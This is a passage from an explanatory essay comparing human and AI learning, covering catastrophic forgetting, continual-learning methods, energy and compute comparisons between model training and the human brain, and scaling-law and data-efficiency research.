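When a neural network learns a new skill, it can lose an old one, because the same parameters contribute to many skills. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. By contrast, an employee who learns a new filing system doesn't usually forget how to write letters.

Suppose a tiny model has two parameters, $a=4$ and $b=6$. Its old skill is to give the answer 10, which it gets by adding them. Its new task uses only $a$ and requires the answer 7. Training on the new task raises $a$ to 7 and leaves $b$ alone, so the old skill now gives 13. The values $a=7$ and $b=3$ would have worked for both tasks, but $b$ would have changed only if the training had also included the old task.

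Ord cites DeepMind's work on Atari games, in which the company had hoped that practice on one game would help its program with others. Instead, this practice usually made it harder for the program to learn another game. The simplest remedy is to mix old material into the new training. This is practical when a developer updates a model for everyone, but it would be very expensive if, after every working day, each user's copy had to be retrained on everything it had already learned.

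Researchers are pursuing several cheaper ways to make learning last. The most common is to have the model save notes in a file and read them in later sessions, without changing its parameters. Notes are easy to inspect and correct, and they can't damage other skills. However, they take up space in the prompt, and the model has to predict what will be useful later. GPT-6 Astra did much worse on ARC-AGI-3 when it relied on brief notes than when the harness preserved its reasoning, so even a very capable model can lose important information when it summarises.

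Test-time training temporarily changes a model's parameters, using the examples in the task at hand. Akyürek and colleagues measured the benefit in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (2024). On a varied collection of difficult tasks, a model scored 50.5% when it read ten examples in its prompt and 57.8% when it also trained on them. With extra computation, the model learned more from the same ten examples. This makes learning more efficient, but the parameter changes usually last only for that task.

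Another method freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of new ones alongside them. A layer that connects 4,096 inputs to 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million parameters. The new parameters for that layer can be two tables, one with 4,096 rows and 8 columns and the other with 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Together the tables contain about 65,500 numbers, or 0.4% as many as the original layer has. A company could keep a separate set of new parameters for each customer and remove the set to get the original model back.

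While the add-on is in use, it can still interfere with old skills. Lin and colleagues tested this in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) by teaching a model new facts and then asking it general-knowledge questions. Ordinary training reduced its score on those questions by 89%, and training a small add-on reduced it by 71%. Their method stores knowledge in many memory slots and changes only those most specific to the new facts. The model learned as much this way as with the other methods, but its score fell by only 11%.

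This is a large improvement, but in remembering facts. A new employee also has to learn when to ask for help, what the manager cares about and which rules people ignore, and nobody writes most of this down as facts to memorise. Jessy Lin has since co-founded Engram, a company that wants its models to be "always training". In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, she argues that poor understanding of new and changing situations limits the usefulness of current models more than a lack of raw intelligence does. Engram sells a solution to this problem, so her view needs support from people with less at stake.

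### Whether models generalise worse than people

Sutskever said on the podcast that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and called this obvious. When Patel observed that models are better than the average person at language, maths and coding, Sutskever agreed, but said the average person is still better at learning.

Sutskever supports the claim with an argument about evolution. People may see and move well because their ancestors did so for hundreds of millions of years, which left them with useful inborn knowledge. But people also reliably learn to program computers, which their distant ancestors never did. He concludes that people probably have a better general method of learning, not just a better starting point.

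The argument works well against the idea that evolution gave people specific knowledge of programming, but less well against the idea that people reuse older abilities. Programming involves language, planning and keeping track of objects, which people did long before computers, and a beginner has also had years of schooling. Sutskever acknowledges that a brain cell may do more computation than researchers assume. If so, part of the human advantage could come from the brain's greater computing power.

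Amodei accepts that models need more data than people do, but doubts that the difference matters. He thinks pretraining lies between evolution and a person's learning, because a model, unlike a brain, starts from random numbers. He places in-context learning between a person's short-term and long-term learning. In his view, then, a model reading a manual should be compared to an employee reading one, while Patel's hundreds of professors belong to an earlier stage.

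Each side has evidence that the other finds hard to explain. A model that can use an unfamiliar programming interface after reading its documentation once has learned quickly, without a large group of experts to teach it. But Dou and colleagues gave leading models everything they needed to know, and most of their answers still failed. Developers also pay for a lot of post-training on ordinary office work, which they would have less reason to do if in-context learning were already as good as a person's quick learning.

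Their sharpest disagreement is about learning on the job. Amodei says that customers rarely complain that a coding model hasn't worked at their company for a year. A new engineer might take six months to understand a large program, while the model can start work once the program is in its prompt. He thinks that broad training and in-context learning may be enough for most of what he expects AI to do. Either way, he thinks there is a good chance of solving continual learning by early 2028.

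Patel replies that programming is unusual because the code itself records much of what a newcomer has to learn. He has tried for years to use models for tasks such as picking the best clips from a transcript. He says they do a seven-out-of-ten job, but he can't help them improve over time as he can a human editor, so he still hires people. He also cites a study in which experienced developers felt more productive with AI tools but completed about 20% less work. The developers in that study used earlier tools, and Amodei, who is not a neutral source, says the gains within Anthropic are now unmistakable.

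Sutskever doesn't think a very capable AI needs to know every job in advance. He imagines something like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but is eager to learn, and whom people could send to become a programmer or a doctor. This is close to System B, the hypothetical machine that learns any skill in an afternoon and keeps it. Today's models know far more than the 15-year-old and can sometimes learn from a page as quickly, but they need the page again in the next session.

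## Energy and computation

Critics of current AI often object to how much energy it uses, as well as how much data. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, the power of two small LED bulbs, whereas the developer xAI assembled its own gas turbines to power the data centre where it trained Grok 4. The energy objection should be tested separately, because a learner can need few examples and still use a lot of energy, as in the tomato-sorting example.

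### Raising a person and training a model

Eighteen years contain about 157,800 hours, so by adulthood a brain has used

$$20\text{ watts}\times157{,}800\text{ hours}\approx3.2\text{ megawatt-hours}$$

A whole body runs on about 100 watts, which comes to 16 megawatt-hours of food energy over the same period.

One of the few detailed public estimates for a leading model concerns Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources used in AI, estimates that the training took 246 million hours of work by Nvidia's H100 chips. It multiplies this by each chip's maximum power of 0.7 kilowatts, by 2.03 for the other computing equipment, and by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion. The last factor is 0.75, because the equipment usually runs below its maximum power:

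$$246\text{ million hours}\times0.7\text{ kW}\times2.03\times1.2\times0.75\approx310\text{ gigawatt-hours}$$

This is about 98,000 times the energy a human brain uses in 18 years, or 20,000 times what the whole body uses in that time. Epoch AI warns that the estimate is very uncertain because it relies on vague public statements by xAI.

It also covers only the final version of the model. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) gives figures for three other developers, including OpenAI, each of which used less than 25% of its research and development computing for final training runs. The rest went to experiments and unreleased models. If xAI is similar, developing Grok 4 took more than four times as much energy as training it, and the ratio to a brain's energy use rises to about 400,000. Later models may have used more, because the power needed to train a leading model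 has roughly doubled every year.

The human total grows too if it includes the energy used for heating, transport, schools and hospitals while raising a child. Epoch AI's figures for the United States imply about 81 megawatt-hours per person per year for all purposes, including industry. Over eighteen years that is about 1,460 megawatt-hours, and Grok 4's training used only about 210 times as much. This total better reflects the energy needed to produce a skilled adult, but the 20-watt figure is better for comparing a brain with a computer.

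### Spreading the training over many users

None of these ratios reflects that a developer trains a model once for all its users, while each child has to learn to read from the beginning.

Ostrovsky estimates that ChatGPT had roughly 1 billion weekly users in June 2026. If a model with that many users took as much energy to train as Grok 4, each user's share of that energy would be 310 watt-hours, which a brain uses in about 15 and a half hours. With 98,000 users, each share would equal the energy a brain uses in 18 years.

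We can also divide the training energy by the number of answers. According to the International Energy Agency's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026), ChatGPT's users were sending 2.5 billion prompts a day in mid-2025. At that rate, a model in service for one year would answer about 913 billion prompts, and its training would add 0.34 watt-hours to each. Including the experiments could raise this to 1.4 watt-hours or more. Ostrovsky's estimate is lower, at about 0.6 watt-hours for a free chatbot's reply to a 100-word message, including both the reply and a share of the development energy. These figures depend heavily on how long the model stays in use and how many people use it.

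### The energy in an answer

Google has published the most detailed measurement by a developer. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, found that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025. They counted the AI chips, the processors and memory that support them, the idle machines Google keeps ready for busy periods, and the cooling and power conversion, but not training, the user's device or the network outside the data centre. A narrower count like those in many earlier studies, mostly covering the active AI chips, would have given 0.10 watt-hours.

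OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours. Elsworth and colleagues point out that he didn't explain how he got this figure, so it is unclear what it includes. A separate Microsoft Research estimate, which the IEA cites, also put the median at 0.34 watt-hours for very large models.

AI models use far more energy on harder tasks. In an IEA comparison, an open model with 70 billion parameters used 0.05 watt-hours for a plain text answer. The estimate rose to 50 watt-hours, a thousand times as much, when the model reasoned at length and worked as an agent, which the IEA took to mean four to six successive calls to the model. These figures cover only the graphics chips. Ritchie, in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, suggests roughly doubling the IEA's text figures to get the total. Peters (2025) mentions an outside estimate, made without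 OpenAI's internal data, of up to 40 watt-hours for a single GPT-5 prompt.

The table converts these amounts into human time.

| Model's task | Energy | Brain at 20 watts | Whole body at 100 watts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini text prompt | 0.24 Wh | 43 seconds | 9 seconds |
| Average ChatGPT query, according to Altman | 0.34 Wh | 1 minute | 12 seconds |
| Free chatbot's reply, with a share of development | 0.6 Wh | 1 minute 48 seconds | 22 seconds |
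| GPT-5 prompt, highest outside estimate | 40 Wh | 2 hours | 24 minutes |
| Agent with reasoning, graphics chips only | 50 Wh | 2.5 hours | 30 minutes |

A model therefore uses less energy than a brain on a short text task if the person would need more than a minute or two. Someone who spends 15 minutes writing a letter uses 5 watt-hours of brain energy, about 20 times as much as the median Gemini prompt, while someone who takes two seconds to remember the capital of France uses about a twentieth as much as the prompt. An agent that uses 50 watt-hours on a task uses less energy than a brain only if the person would need more than two and a half hours. The person would use less energy on a spreadsheet task that takes them an hour, and the agent would use less on one that takes them a full day.

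These comparisons assume that the results are equally good. If the user spends five minutes checking the model's letter, her brain uses about seven times as much energy as the model used to write it.

### Altman's comparison with food

In February 2026, an interviewer in India asked Altman about AI's electricity use. According to TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Sam Altman*, he objected that people compare the energy used to train a model with the energy a person needs for a single answer. "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human," he said, citing 20 years of life and the food eaten in that time. *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he thought it fairer to compare the energy a trained model uses to answer a question with the energy a person uses. By that measure, he said, AI had "probably" already caught up.

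Altman is right that the comparison he complained about is lopsided, and the published figures support his conclusion for short written tasks. They provide less evidence about agents, and his own figure of 0.34 watt-hours predates GPT-5.

But training a model takes far more energy than a person gets from food. Twenty years at 100 watts is 17.5 megawatt-hours, so the energy used to train Grok 4 equals the food energy of about 17,700 people over that time. Training energy per user is comparable to one person's food energy only if the model has a large number of users.

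We can also spread the energy a person's brain used while she was growing up over her working hours. Suppose she works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years. Her brain's first 18 years then add about 39 watt-hours to each working hour, which raises the energy used for the 15-minute letter from 5 watt-hours to 15. The free chatbot's 0.6 watt-hours, which also includes a share of development, is still much lower. This method is odd, though, because it attributes her entire childhood to her job.

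Altman also wanted to count evolution, including the 100 billion people who have ever lived and who worked out how to avoid predators and do science. If we count them for the person, we also have to count them for the model, because it learned science from text those people wrote and its developers are products of the same evolution.

Another objection is that a person eats whether or not she writes the letter. Her brain uses nearly as much energy at rest as when she is thinking hard, so giving the task to a model adds the model's electricity use and saves almost none of her energy. Altman's comparison shows how efficiently each does the work, not that using AI lowers energy consumption. Some critics also objected on moral grounds to treating a person's upbringing as a production cost. Futurism called Altman's remarks tone-deaf and said that AI leaders often sound contemptuous of the human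 race.

### Counting operations instead of watts

Energy use depends on the hardware as well as the method of learning. To separate the two, we can compare how much computation each learner does, measured in FLOP (arithmetic operations such as additions or multiplications).

The brain's computing power can't be measured directly, so Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimated how powerful a computer would have to be to do everything a brain can, given the right software. He consulted more than 30 experts and relied mainly on estimates of the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail. For example, if each of the brain's 150 trillion connections carried one signal a second, and each signal took ten operations to model, the computer would need to perform $1.5\times10^{15}$ operations a second.

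Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that $10^{15}$ FLOP per second would be enough. Over 18 years, or about $5.7\times10^{8}$ seconds, that comes to

$$10^{15}\times5.7\times10^{8}\approx6\times10^{23}\text{ FLOP}$$

Epoch AI lists Grok 4's training as the largest known training run, at about $5\times10^{26}$ FLOP, or roughly 900 times the human figure. Ostrovsky says recent training runs for leading models involve around $10^{26}$ FLOP, which would be about 180 times the human figure.

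Carlsmith's estimate is very uncertain, and the ratio changes with it.

| FLOP per second for the brain | Carlsmith's view | Total over 18 years | Grok 4's training compared with the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{13}$ | Low end of the plausible range | $6\times10^{21}$ | About 90,000 times as much |
| $10^{15}$ | More likely than not to be enough | $6\times10^{23}$ | About 900 times as much |
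| $10^{17}$ | High end of the plausible range | $6\times10^{25}$ | About 9 times as much |
| $10^{21}$ | Less than a 10% chance of needing more | $6\times10^{29}$ | About a thousandth as much |

Carlsmith says his number is not the brain's "equivalent" in FLOP. The brain may not perform anything like arithmetic operations, and much less computation might produce the same results. His estimate is also for a computer running a finished mind, and he notes that training a system usually takes far more computation than running it. An image-recognition program he cites needed about $10^{10}$ FLOP to classify a picture but $10^{19}$, a billion times as many, to train. A brain learns while it runs, so its 18-year total covers both learning and running. We therefore can't say with any confidence that people learn with 900 times less computation than Grok 4, though within Carlsmith's plausible range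 they do use less.

Once trained, a model probably does less computation than a person to answer a question. Ostrovsky estimates that a chatbot's response takes around 100 trillion operations. If a brain performs $10^{15}$ operations a second, it does that many in a tenth of a second, which is less time than a person needs to read the question.

Byrnes thinks a single gaming graphics card could train and run a human-level AI, given a much better learning algorithm. If he is right, most of the computation in today's training runs makes up for poor methods. He was responding to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, which argues that training such a system would take at least 1,000 times more computing power than the best consumer card offers. The essay is less certain about whether running the system would also take more than one card, since a trained model can be much smaller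 than the system that produced it.

### What one game costs

ARC Prize has published costs for AI systems and humans playing the same ARC-AGI-3 games. GPT-6 Astra's best run, which scored 99.9%, cost $18,817. ARC Prize paid human testers $115 for a 90-minute session in which they attempted about nine games, or $12.78 per attempt, plus $5 for each game they finished. It also estimated what it would cost to power a tester's brain with electricity. A brain running at 20 watts would use 0.03 kilowatt-hours in 90 minutes, which would cost 0.6 cents at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 0.067 cents per game.

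These three figures measure different things. Astra's cost covers all 55 games in the hidden test, which works out to about $342 per game, or 27 times the tester's basic fee. Testers receive that fee for each attempt, whether or not they succeed. In the published records for the public games, people finished 42% of their attempts. At that rate, a completed game costs about $35 including the bonus, and Astra costs about ten times as much per game. The hidden games are harder, so the true difference may be smaller.

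The $342 presumably reflects OpenAI's prices, which have to cover chips, buildings and staff as well as electricity. Most of the tester's fee pays for her time and willingness to turn up. The 0.067 cents covers only the brain's energy, priced at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is far below the cost of food. At that rate, a day's food for a whole body would cost 48 cents.

ARC Prize doesn't give the electricity Astra used, so we can only make a cautious guess at how its energy use compares with a person's. By Epoch AI's figures, electricity made up about 5% to 13% of the cost of training Grok 4. If it made up only 1% of Astra's $342, Astra would have used about 17 kilowatt-hours per game at the same electricity price, roughly 5,000 times as much as the tester's brain. So although Astra used fewer actions than most successful players, it probably used far more energy.

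Spending more computation on each move didn't necessarily make a run more expensive. When Astra had to rely on its own notes, ARC Prize paid $49,791 for a run with reasoning turned off and $26,098 for one at maximum effort, which scored much higher. This may be because a player that understands a game sooner makes fewer moves, and each move costs money.

### Falling energy per task and what hardware can tell us

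The energy needed for a given task has been falling fast. Elsworth and colleagues report a 33-fold reduction for the median Gemini prompt in one year, though what people ask may also have changed. According to the IEA, energy per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Leading chips have gained about 30% to 40% a year in performance per watt over the past decade, although progress is slowing. Better software contributes more. The IEA cites an estimate that the computation needed to train a language model to a given standard halves every eight months. Together, these two trends would cut the energy needed to reach that standard by almost three-quarters each year.

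A model of a given ability needs less energy than it used to, which brings its energy use closer to a brain's. But developers have used the savings to build larger models and give them harder tasks, so the newest models use a growing multiple of the brain's energy.

Part of the ratio has nothing to do with how either one learns. Dividing Grok 4's total computation by its chip-hours gives an average of about $5.6\times10^{14}$ FLOP per second for each H100, so by Carlsmith's central estimate about two of these chips match a brain. With their share of the cooling and other equipment, they draw roughly 2,200 watts against the brain's 20. The energy ratio of 98,000 then splits into two parts:

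$$98{,}000\approx880\times110$$

Grok 4's training used about 880 times as much computation as a brain does in 18 years, and each operation took about 110 times as much energy. If Carlsmith's low figure of $10^{13}$ is right, the chips are already about as efficient as the brain, and nearly all of the difference in energy use comes from the amount of computation. If the figure is $10^{17}$, the brain is about 11,000 times as efficient as the chips, and most of the difference comes from the hardware.

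The brain probably uses energy more efficiently partly because it stores and processes information in the same place. A conventional computer has to move data between memory and processor, and the IEA says this movement accounts for a growing share of the energy AI systems use.

Suppose xAI could repeat the same training on chips that used 1/110 of the energy. Grok 4 would train on the same text, make the same mistakes and finish with the same parameters. Chollet's formula counts information and Goertzel's measure counts computation, so neither would rate its intelligence differently. Bennett's definition includes energy, so the saving would count, but only as a fact about the whole system.

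Cheap hardware could still help a system learn from fewer examples by allowing it to be larger, since larger networks generally need fewer examples. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that human evolution took this route, because a lifetime provides limited experience but a brain could add connections with only some extra food. Developers have had cheap text and expensive chips, so they have trained smaller networks on more text.

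## Whether larger models or better methods can close the gap

Larger networks generally need fewer examples than smaller ones, so making AI systems much larger might get them to learn more like people. Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that greater size alone can't be enough. Using a well-known formula for how language models improve, he calculates that even an infinitely large model would need about a tenth of the data, whereas people learn from thousands to millions of times less. Premise 3, that greater scale and known methods will not remove the shortfall, depends on whether he is right about size and on how much data better training methods could save.

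### The Chinchilla scaling law

The formula is a scaling law, which predicts a model's error from its number of parameters and its amount of training data. To find it, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They measured each model's loss, which is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Better predictions mean a lower loss, and a loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%. The law they fitted is

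$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $L$ is the loss, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain for a perfect model, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from limited training. $A$ and $B$ set the size of these two terms, while $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how quickly they shrink. With $\alpha=0.34$, for example, doubling the number of parameters cuts the second term by about 21%.

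In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) later corrected the constants. They recovered the results of 245 training runs from the colours of the points in a published chart and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early.

| Source of the constants | $E$ | $A$ | $B$ | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 406.4 | 410.7 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
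| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 482.0 | 2,085.4 | 0.348 | 0.366 |

The law became famous because it showed that developers were making their models too large for the amount of text they used. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. With the corrected constants, its size term is 0.05 and its data term is 0.13. Hoffmann and colleagues used about the same amount of computation to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, for which both terms are about 0.08. Chinchilla has the lower total, and it did outperform Gopher on a wide range of tests.

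### An infinitely large model

Training takes about $6ND$ operations, so a developer with a fixed amount of computation has to halve the tokens to double the parameters. The loss is lowest when a small shift in either direction gains nothing, which happens when

$$\alpha\,\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}=\beta\,\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

A model that meets this condition is called compute-optimal. Its size term is $\beta/\alpha$ times its data term, so the two terms sum to $(1+\beta/\alpha)$ times the data term.

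If the number of parameters now grows without limit, the size term disappears. The data term can then grow by a factor of $1+\beta/\alpha$ without raising the loss. Since that term is $B/D^{\beta}$, the model can reach the same loss with a smaller amount of data, $D'$, where

$$\frac{D}{D'}=\left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The 2022 constants put the possible reduction in data at a factor of about 8.5, and the corrected ones at about 7.1, so Patel's "factor of ~10" is slightly too high. The factor depends only on the two exponents, so it is the same for compute-optimal models of any size. With the corrected constants, a model trained on 100 trillion tokens would still need at least about 14 trillion, which is 70,000 times the 200 million words that Patel estimates a person encounters by adulthood.

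The factor can be much larger for a model that isn't compute-optimal. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, note that developers now train some models on as many as 2,000 tokens per parameter, because a small model is cheaper to run. For a model with 10 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, the factor is about 80 with the 2022 constants and about 180 with the corrected ones. Most of those tokens were needed only because the model is small, but even an infinitely large model would need more than 110 billion tokens to match it, over 500 times a person's words. Patel estimates that the leading models have about 5 trillion parameters and trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. A model of that size trained on 100 trillion tokens is close to compute-optimal, so the smaller factor applies to it.

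### How far the law can stretch

Patel's calculation applies the law far outside the range of the experiments behind it. A compute-optimal model has about one parameter for every 20 training tokens. If the brain has 150 trillion connections, a person has about 750,000 connections for every word encountered by age 18.

The few runs that went even slightly in this direction fitted badly. Besiroglu and colleagues found five runs, all with less than 0.4 tokens per parameter, whose losses were up to 70% higher than those of runs with similar computation. They could not explain these losses and left the five runs out of their main fit. If very large models do that badly with little data, the true limit is even lower than Patel's. But a large model trained on few tokens also has its parameters adjusted few times, so these runs may have ended before the models had learned all they could from the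 text.

Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, confirmed that the law makes its largest errors when parameters and data are far out of balance. It treats the effects of size and data as independent, whereas in their experiments increasing both together helped more than the law predicted. They corrected this by raising the sum of the two terms to a power $k$:

$$L=E+\big(A\,N^{-\alpha}+B\,D^{-\beta}\big)^{k}$$

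This reduced the average error from 5.17% to 0.70% on three runs of their own that were larger than any used for fitting. The new law doesn't strengthen the case for larger models. Keeping the loss fixed still means keeping the sum in brackets fixed, so the same derivation applies, and the fitted exponents give factors from about 2.6 to 8.6. So far, different constants haven't changed the nature of the result, as Patel predicted.

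A more serious difficulty is that $D$ measures both the amount of text and the length of training, because the models of Hoffmann and colleagues saw each piece of text at most once. In explaining the third term, they mention both the limited sample of text and the limited number of training steps. The law therefore can't predict what a huge model would learn by going over a small amount of text many times, which is closer to the situation of a person, who has a limited life but can think about the same event repeatedly.

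The calculation also fixes the loss at a level that people don't reach. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* notes that even GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, seems to predict the next token better than people do, though it is far worse than people at most other things. A person with 200 million words of experience can run a business but can't match a leading model at guessing the next word of a random web page. Patel concludes that humans are "on a different scaling curve altogether". That may be true, but a curve relating data to loss can't show how far apart people and models are, because people acquire their abilities without reaching such a low loss.

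### The size of the brain

Patel made the calculation in reply to the idea that people learn efficiently because their brains are so large. If one connection between nerve cells counts as one parameter, a brain with 150 trillion connections is about 30 times as large as a model with 5 trillion parameters.

The corrected law supports this idea only weakly. Suppose a model with 5 trillion parameters is trained on 100 trillion tokens. Under the law, a model 30 times as large would still need about 20 trillion tokens, a fifth as many, to reach the same loss.

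Nobody knows how many parameters in an artificial network are equivalent to one connection between nerve cells. In 2021, Beniaguev and colleagues found that an artificial network needed five to eight layers to imitate a detailed simulation of one nerve cell, which suggests that a connection is equivalent to many parameters. But they didn't test the reverse, and using nerve cells to imitate an artificial network could be similarly inefficient. Much of what a nerve cell does may also be irrelevant to thinking. Byrnes compares the cell to a transistor, which takes 22 parameters to describe physically but only has to switch on and off.

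If the law holds, the exchange rate makes little difference, because even an infinitely large model would save only slightly more data than one 30 times as large. Size can explain most of human efficiency only if the law fails at sizes comparable to the brain's, or if the gap is much smaller than Patel thinks.

*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* gives several reasons to doubt that the number of connections matters so much. Brain volume has only a modest effect on human intelligence, and children can recover surprisingly well after surgeons remove half of the brain. Ravens and parrots have very small brains, yet their behavior is nearly as complex as that of chimpanzees. These facts are about ability, though, and don't show how many examples a person with a smaller brain needs to learn something.

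### Getting more from the same text

Better methods could reduce the data needed for learning further than larger models can. Most known methods use extra computation to learn more from each example, as game-playing programs do when they practise inside a world model.

The simplest way to get more training from a limited amount of text is to repeat it, but Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that the benefit fades soon after the fourth pass. With enough repetition, the model starts to memorise the text, and its predictions on new text get worse. Kim and colleagues saw this when they limited models to 200 million tokens of web text. Even after they chose the best number of passes for each size, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

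Stronger weight decay, in which the training program shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, solved the problem. A learned pattern tends to fade unless it recurs in the text and is reinforced. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount of weight decay. With this change, larger models again did better than smaller ones, and the best one matched what the older methods would have achieved with 2.09 times as much text.

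The next improvement was an ensemble, a group of models trained separately whose predictions are combined. Models that start from different random numbers learn different patterns from the same text. Three models of 300 million parameters each performed better together than Kim and colleagues predicted a single model of unlimited size would. The gain from their best ensemble, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, was equivalent to training on 3.75 times as much text. They estimate that the gain from an unlimited number of models of unlimited size would be equivalent to 5.17 times as much.

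If each of the ensemble's five models made 16 passes through the text, as the method implies, the ensemble used about 11,000 times as much computation as a compute-optimal model would use on a single pass. Running the finished system can take much less computation. Kim and colleagues trained one small model on text written by an ensemble of eight, and the small model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

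They also tried the method on a model that already had general training. Eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text did better together than one copy trained on all 73 billion. Part of this gain came from correcting poor settings in the original training, since using smaller batches alone raised the average score after training on the 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%.

Other researchers have extended this work. In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) adjusted settings such as weight decay to suit each model's size. Combined with ensembles, this gave 14% lower perplexity on 100 million tokens than earlier methods. (Perplexity is $e^{L}$, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.) *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), from qlabs.sh, has a larger self-reported gain, with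 an ensemble matching a standard model trained on ten times as much text. *q0* (2026) builds its ensemble from snapshots of a model at different points in training, so every member need not be trained from the beginning.

More chips can't always speed up pretraining on repeated data. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) points out that the best results may require so many sequential training steps that a developer would run out of time before running out of computation.

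### Inventing more data

Developers can also make new text from the text they have. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, had another model rewrite each web page up to 32 times. Training on the rewritten pages as well as the originals worked as well as training on 1.48 times as much real text. Splitting a page into parts and having the other model write reasoning to connect them raised this to 1.80 times. But the rewriting model was Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta had trained on trillions of tokens, so some of its knowledge may have reached the smaller model being trained. The researchers give reasons to think this doesn't explain all of the benefit, including other experiments in which models improved by learning from their own output.

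Yang and colleagues mostly avoided this problem in their 2025 work on synthetic bootstrapped pretraining. They found pairs of related documents in the training text, trained a model to write the second document from the first, and used it to produce new documents. For example, the model might learn to turn a news report about a flood into an explanation of how rivers overflow. It learned only from the original text, although the researchers used an outside model to find the pairs. On question-answering tests, the method achieved up to about 60% of the improvement that came from having 20 times as much real text. Each additional token usually helps less than the one before, so matching that result with real text would usually take less than 12 times the original amount.

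Generating text can take less than a third of the total cost. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) reports that its method spent 27% of the total cost on generating text for a model with 400 million parameters, and 19% for one with 1.1 billion.

A third approach starts with data that contain no language. In 2026, Lee and colleagues (not the group that studied newborn chicks) trained models on cellular automata before training them on text. A cellular automaton is a grid whose cells all change according to the same rule, based only on neighbouring cells. The researchers chose a random rule for each grid and had the model predict how the grid would develop, so the model had to work out the rule from what it had already seen. They hoped this would also teach it to find hidden patterns in text. The training lowered their largest model's perplexity on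 text by 5.7%, and it helped more than preliminary training on ten times as much web text.

In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect with settings like those of the original study, getting a 5.4% improvement. Most of it disappeared when they gave the table of token meanings smaller random starting numbers, because the ordinary model improved enough to catch up. When both models had the same total computation, using the artificial data never gave better predictions than training only on text, even if that meant repeating the same 100 million tokens. The models also forgot what they had learned from the grids once they moved on to text.

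The method did help when Stern and colleagues allowed extra computation and limited the text to 50 million or 100 million tokens, which is close to what a child hears. The advantage was gone by a billion tokens. So the method may be useful to a learner with very little text, but it doesn't offer a way to train leading models on much less text.

The table gives the scale and cost of the main tests.

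| Method | Distinct text | Model size | Gain | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating text up to four times | Up to hundreds of billions of tokens | Up to 9 billion parameters | Nearly as good as four times the text | None, compared with using fresh text |
| Strong weight decay and ensembles | 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens | Up to five models of 1.4 billion | 3.75 times the text measured, 5.17 predicted | Very large |
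| *NanoGPT Slowrun* ensemble | 100 million tokens | 18 billion in total | 10 times the text, self-reported | Very large |
| Rewriting and connecting passages | 200 million tokens | 300 million | 1.48 to 1.80 times the text | Large, plus an outside model |
| Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining | Up to 1 trillion training tokens, including invented text | 3 billion and 6 billion | Up to 60% of the benefit of 20 times the text | Moderate, for finding pairs and writing |
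| Cellular automata before text | Various | Up to 1.6 billion | 5.7% lower perplexity, but no gain over a better-tuned model | Small |

These gains are much smaller than the gap in how many words models and people learn from. Kim and colleagues compared their method with large models that had already trained on the text more than once, so their 5.17-fold gain may come on top of much of the gain from size. If a developer could get both gains in full, they would cut the data needed by a factor of about 37. A model that now uses 100 trillion tokens would then need 2.7 trillion, still over 13,000 times what a person takes in.

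The gap is much smaller if a person's experience includes everything the senses deliver. If that input is compressed as an image-reading model might compress it, the training sets of recent open models are only 150 to 400 times as large as a person's, and a 37-fold saving would reduce that to between 4 and 11 times. The calculation is loose, since nobody has tested the methods on a child's stream of experience. But it means known methods could leave either a small gap or an enormous one, depending on what counts as data.

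The savings also may not grow with scale. Kim and colleagues tested their methods on up to 1.6 billion tokens, about a ten-thousandth of what a large model uses. As they added text, the loss fell at nearly the same rate with every method, which suggests that the saving stays at about fivefold for any amount of text. To close a gap of thousands of times, researchers would need to combine many such savings or find a method that makes the loss fall faster with each additional token.

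### An untested proposal

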